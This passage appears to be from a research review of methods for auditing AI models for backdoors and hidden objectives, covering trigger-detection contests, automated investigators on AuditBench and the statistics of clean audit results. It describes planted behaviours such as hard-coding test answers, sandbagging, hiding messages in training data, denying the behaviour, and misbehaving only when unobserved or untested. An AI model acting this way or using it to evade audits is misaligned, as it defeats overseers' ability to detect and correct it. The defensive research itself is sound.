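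Photo filters were easier to detect than local patches. In the September 2022 round, the accuracy of the better detectors on backdoored models fell by more than 20% when the models had no filter trigger. A patch-inversion tool missed every filter in other experiments, but the TrojAI teams had 288 example models to learn from, and some of their detectors looked for statistical oddities in the weights without reconstructing a trigger. A trigger that is hard to invert can still be easy to detect if the auditor has many examples of models with the same kind of backdoor, but an auditor who suspects an unknown concept has none.

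The organisers also tested the detectors on models whose backdoors worked less reliably. This matters because concept triggers can also be unreliable. The object triggers in Casper and colleagues' image classifier worked on only about a third of pictures. In a question-answering round, most detectors lost little accuracy on weak backdoors. In the language-model round, the four best detectors scored perfectly on strong backdoors, but on 12 models with weaker ones, the worst of the four did little better than guessing.

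Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models are an unsolved problem, partly because attackers can use abstract concepts or the context of a conversation as triggers. They say such attacks make traditional detection methods obsolete. This is a reasonable expectation, but the programme did not test it, because no text round used such a trigger.

### Guessing secret objects

Two public contests on language models, the Trojan Detection Challenge and a competition at the SaTML 2024 conference, asked entrants for strings. A third contest, on an image classifier, asked for concepts. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for the classifier's four secret object triggers. Entrants knew which class each trigger led to and had to name the object. Two of the five entries named all four objects, and the five entries together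 got 15 of 20 guesses right.

One of the two perfect entries, TextCAVs by Angus Nicolson, tested a list of named concepts. It uses CLIP, a model that represents words and pictures in a shared form, to turn a concept's name into a direction $v_c$ in the classifier's activations $h$. It then measures how much a small step in that direction would raise the score $z_k$ of the suspicious class:

$$S_c = v_c \cdot \nabla_h z_k$$

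TextCAVs calculates each concept's value for both the suspect model and an ordinary classifier, then ranks the concepts by the difference. The comparison is needed because some concepts, such as wheels, should raise the score for "lawn mower" in any classifier. If "spoon" raises that score much more in the suspect model than in the ordinary one, it is a good candidate for the trigger.

Nicolson made the list by having a language model suggest words similar to each of the classifier's 1,000 class names. The list had to include other words because Casper and colleagues had chosen triggers that were not class names. The contest shows that a search by name can recover an object trigger when the auditor has the weights, the target class, a clean model and a list that includes the object.

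Styles were much harder to identify. Another entry, FEUD, reconstructs a trigger as a picture, describes it in words and then redraws it. Reese and colleagues report that 85% of 100 people who saw FEUD's pictures picked the correct trigger from eight options when it was a fork, and 88% did when it was a sandwich. Only 13% did for jaguar fur and 5% each for elephant skin and wood grain, where guessing would give 12.5%. FEUD described the elephant-skin trigger as a plate of food with a banana on it. Its developers had designed it for patches, but most other entries also did badly on styles.

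### Auditing games with language models

In 2025, Anthropic ran an auditing game in which four teams examined a language model with a secret objective. The model had learned to exploit supposed errors in the reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training. Each of the 52 errors, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, gave the model a narrow habit tied to a particular kind of request. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams detected the objective. Detecting the objective is a weaker result than recovering the triggers, because a team could identify the general objective without listing the requests that set off each habit.

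The auditors did worse in a later game, where they had to say which of five models were deliberately underperforming, and on which tests. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that the auditing team classified only one of the five correctly.

People can take part in a given blind audit only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an automated investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 planted behaviours. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents about it. The researchers then trained each model to deny the behaviour, using one of two methods.

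Eight of the behaviours clearly depend on the topic, the task or the user:

- withholding information when a user might harm animals
- giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers
- faking solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the test answers
- hiding messages about AI welfare in text that the model believes is synthetic training data
- inventing citations about AI safety
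- leaving loopholes when writing reward functions
- favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions
- criticising specific laws that regulate AI

Flattery, self-promotion and attempts at emotional bonding appear in ordinary conversation. The remaining three behaviours, such as growing more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, fall in between.

The investigator could always chat with the model, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. At the end it gave ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. The table shows the average over 16 runs on each model.

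| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing varied pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages in varied settings | 53.2% |
| Continuing varied openings of an answer | 51.6% |
| Reading summaries of an automated tester's conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three best tools, a second language model wrote up to 100 different prompts at a time and ran them all. Without this help, the same techniques did no better than plain chat, mainly because the investigator rarely used them well.

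The best tool's 58% average success rate combines very different results for the two ways of planting a behaviour. On models trained on documents, it succeeded 87% or 83% of the time, depending on how the model had learned to deny its behaviour. For the average to be 58%, it must have succeeded about 31% of the time on models trained on conversations. On the most resistant models, no tool beat plain chat by more than about two percentage points.

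The clearest case of recovering a condition was the model that was always positive to Anthropic researchers. Plain chat rarely exposed this, because the investigator had no reason to claim to work there. When the investigator made the model write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated staff from different AI companies, and succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The model leaked its training prompts, as models do under Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner, but here the leaked text had a shared meaning and the investigator did not need an exact string.

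Internal features also helped the investigator find topics to ask about. On one version of the model that criticised AI laws, the investigator succeeded in one run out of 16 with plain chat, and in eight with features from a sparse autoencoder, several of which concerned AI governance and regulation. But a relevant clue did not always lead to the right guess. For the model that faked programming solutions, the features pointed to competitive programming, but the investigator still asked general questions about puzzles and code.

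These success rates don't measure false alarms. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour and the investigator always had to make ten guesses, so it could never report that a model was clean. Nobody checked whether its guesses predicted the model's behaviour on new prompts. A more capable investigator might do better, since this one failed partly because it used its tools poorly.

Kocher and colleagues gave an auditing agent based on GPT-5 a different kind of clue. Their method compares a fine-tuned model with the model it started from, using ordinary web text. For each possible next token $v$ after a text $x$, it calculates

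$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{tuned}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{base}}(x)$$

where $\ell^v$ is the score a model gives the token before converting scores to probabilities. The method then counts how often each token is among those whose scores rose most. A model trained on documents about baking cakes may favour the word "cake" even in the middle of an unrelated article, so the auditor doesn't need to guess the topic first.

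On models with planted biases, one pass over the text produced words related to about a third of the biases. The agent also guessed the topic of a model's training more accurately with these words than with words from an older comparison method. However, some behaviours that depended on the language of the question appeared only when the team used multilingual text. If a trigger is a narrow condition, the comparison texts may have to be close to it, so part of the original search problem would remain.

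### How many random prompts an auditor needs

The simplest audit gives the model many everyday prompts and looks for the hidden behaviour. If a share $p$ of prompts meets the condition and the behaviour always follows, the chance of at least one hit in $n$ prompts is $1-(1-p)^n$. For small $p$, this reaches 95% when

$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

A condition met by one prompt in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 prompts to find, and a condition met by one in a million takes about three million.

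Real audits need more prompts, because the behaviour may not always appear and the auditor may not always notice it. If $a$ is the attack success rate and $d$ is the chance that the auditor recognises the behaviour, the audit needs $3/(p\,a\,d)$ prompts. If the trigger works 35% of the time and the auditor notices half of the slanted answers, the number of prompts rises from 30,000 to about 171,000.

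False alarms add to the work. If the trigger always works, an auditor who samples 30,000 prompts can expect about three real hits. A grading program that wrongly flags 1% of normal answers would add about 300 false ones. The auditor could remove many of these by running each flagged prompt several times and on other models.

One hit is also far too few to work out the condition. The auditor would need about 157,000 prompts for a 95% chance of at least ten hits. Stopping at the first confirmed hit and writing variations of that prompt usually takes less work.

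The same formula limits what the auditor can conclude after finding nothing. After 30,000 prompts without a hit, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the behaviour appears, in a form the auditor would notice, on fewer than about one in 10,000 prompts from that source. A service that answers ten million prompts a day could still produce the behaviour about 1,000 times a day. The limit applies only to the source tested, so prompts from a customer-service chatbot provide almost no evidence about how a model writes code.

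### What a list of concepts changes

An auditor with a list of candidate concepts can write prompts about each one, so it no longer matters how rare the concept is in everyday use. If a trigger works 35% of the time, seven prompts on the right concept have a 95% chance of activating it at least once, so a list of 1,000 concepts takes 7,000 prompts. If the auditor notices every hit, random sampling would need about 86,000 prompts for the same chance when the concept occurs in one prompt in 10,000, and 8.6 million when it occurs in one in a million.

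If the concept is not on the list, the auditor can find it only by chance. If it appears in the 7,000 prompts as often as in everyday use, in one of every 10,000, the auditor has about a 22% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. For the rarer concept, the chance is about 0.2%.

A related entry on the list can help, depending on which concept is broader. If the trigger is any mention of fruit and the list contains "lemons", every prompt about lemons contains the trigger. If the trigger is lemons and the list contains only "fruit", most prompts will be about other fruit. If one fruit prompt in 20 mentions lemons, seven prompts have only about a 30% chance of activating the backdoor. Specific entries are therefore safer than broad ones, but you need more of them to cover the same topics.

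Suppose an auditor initially gives a model a 10% chance of having a backdoor, and thinks that the list would include the trigger concept in 60% of such cases. If the search would catch any concept on the list but finds nothing, the chance of a backdoor falls to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.4}{0.1 \times 0.4 + 0.9} \approx 4\%$$

With a list that would include the concept 90% of the time, the chance would fall to about 1%. Running more prompts on the same list would barely help, because the remaining doubt is whether the list leaves out the concept. Sparse autoencoders, leaked user messages and comparisons with a base model may therefore be most useful for adding entries to the list. A few irrelevant entries do little harm, as in Qin's blind search for the astrology trigger.

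Combinations make the list much longer. A list of 1,000 concepts contains 499,500 pairs, so testing one pair per prompt would take that many prompts. An auditor could put ten concepts into each prompt, which covers 45 pairs. With concepts chosen at random, about 33,000 such prompts would have a 95% chance of including any particular pair. This works only if a brief mention is enough to meet the condition, so it would not help with styles.

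### What a clean result supports

Hughes and colleagues point out that an auditor often can't use every method, because an attacker may have deleted the poisoned training data and a downloaded model may not have a trustworthy clean version. The table shows what each kind of search needs and how much the auditor can conclude if the search finds nothing.

| Search | What the auditor needs | What a clean result supports |
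|---|---|---|
| Random prompts | The model's answers and a suspected behaviour | An upper limit on how often the behaviour appears on prompts from the same source |
| Prompts about listed concepts | The model's answers, a suspected behaviour and a list of concepts | The listed concepts probably do not activate the behaviour at the success rate assumed |
| Trigger inversion | Weights, clean inputs and usually a target output | The search found no trigger of the form it can express, such as a short string or a patch |
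| Scan of leaked text | Weights and the model's chat format | The model does not readily reproduce repeated text that works as a trigger |
| Search for internal features behind a known output | Weights, a sparse autoencoder and the output | Very little, because these searches have missed known conditions |
| Comparison with a reference model | A closely matched clean model and either the weights or the output scores | The two models do not differ noticeably on the texts used |
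| Search of the training data | The full data and a suspected behaviour | The data contain no obvious examples of the behaviour, if the data are complete |
| Automated investigator | Access to chat, plus any tools | No known amount, until somebody measures how often it misses behaviours in similar models |

A developer checking its own model has the weights, the training data and earlier versions of the model, so it can use every method in the table. An outside auditor who has only downloaded the model can't search the training data and often has no reference model. If neither finds a trigger, the auditor should be less confident than the developer in claiming that the model has none.

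Most of these searches also require the auditor to suspect a particular behaviour. An auditor looking for hostile answers about politicians could read the code a model writes for 30,000 prompts without noticing a security hole. Auditors who find nothing should therefore report which behaviour they looked for as well as which kind of trigger, for example, "We found no public figure on this list whose mention makes the model's answers hostile."

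Several clean results are more convincing if the methods have different weaknesses. PICCOLO and DBS both search for words, so a model that passes both could still have a backdoor triggered by biblical style. Rewriting prompts in 20 styles would add more evidence than a third word search. Similarly, in TrojAI, combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining detectors from one team, though the improvement was less consistent on a second set of hidden models.

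### Confirming a candidate concept

Once a search suggests a concept, the auditor has to check whether it describes the trigger condition. The prompts from the search are unsuitable for this, because the auditor chose the description to fit them. For a fairer test, the auditor first writes the description as a rule, such as "the hidden reply appears when the prompt mentions an edible fruit". Another person or model that has not seen the search then writes new prompts of three kinds.

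Held-out positives are prompts that fit the proposed rule in different ways from those used in the search. If the proposed trigger is fruit, they might mention a quince, a smoothie recipe or an orchard harvest, and some should be in other languages. If the behaviour appears for "banana" and "apple" but for none of these prompts, the trigger may be a few common words rather than the concept of fruit.

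Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but don't fit the proposed rule. If the rule is that the prompt mentions fruit, near misses might mention carrots, Apple laptops or the fruits of someone's labour. If the behaviour also appears for carrots, the rule is too narrow, and the trigger may be fresh produce in general. For a rule with two parts, the near misses should include prompts that contain each part alone.

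The remaining prompts are ordinary requests, which show how often the behaviour appears without any trigger. The auditor should also run all three kinds on a clean model, if one is available, since some concepts change any model's answers.

Near misses are especially efficient for choosing between two rules. Suppose an auditor can't tell whether a trigger is Joe Biden or American presidents in general. More questions about Biden won't help, because the behaviour would be expected under both rules. Ten questions about other presidents are enough if the behaviour would appear on 80% of such questions under the broad rule and 5% under the narrow one. If the auditor chooses the broad rule when the behaviour appears on three or more of the ten, and the narrow one otherwise, the choice would be wrong about 1% of the time if the narrow rule is true and less than 0.01% of the time if the broad rule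 is true.

If the rule fails, the auditor can revise it, but then needs new prompts to test the revision. The final report should state how often the behaviour appeared on positives and on each group of near misses, not just the overall accuracy.

AuditBench could include such a test with little extra work. Sheshadri and colleagues' training conversations already include borderline scenarios in which the behaviour should not appear. New scenarios of this kind could test whether an investigator's description predicts where the behaviour stops.

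### Triggers that depend on what the model believes

Some conditions concern the model's situation, such as whether it is being tested, who is supervising it or whether its output will be used to train other models. For example, one AuditBench behaviour appears only when the model believes it is producing synthetic training data.

Such a condition undermines the sampling calculation, which assumes that the audit prompts resemble those the model will receive in use. If the model misbehaves only on prompts it does not classify as tests, and it classifies every audit prompt as a test, the chance of triggering the misbehaviour is zero however many prompts are used. A clean result would then be evidence only about how the model behaves during audits.

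TrojAI's organisers briefly explored a related case by placing simulated agents in a simple world where an observer was sometimes present and the rewards favoured waiting until the observer could no longer intervene. None of the agents learned this strategy through ordinary training, but the organisers could easily plant it by poisoning the training data. Auditors therefore can't assume such a condition is too complicated for an attacker to plant.

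An auditor can still treat the situation as a candidate concept and test it with pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair would make the same request, but one would suggest that a person will review the answer and the other that nobody will. The auditor should word each situation in several unrelated ways, to check that the model isn't just reacting to a fixed phrase.

This test fails if the model detects that both prompts in a pair are part of an audit. Where privacy rules allow, prompts from real use are better than invented ones because they contain the ordinary detail that tests tend to lack. Checking the model's answers after release also matters because it covers situations that an audit can only imitate.
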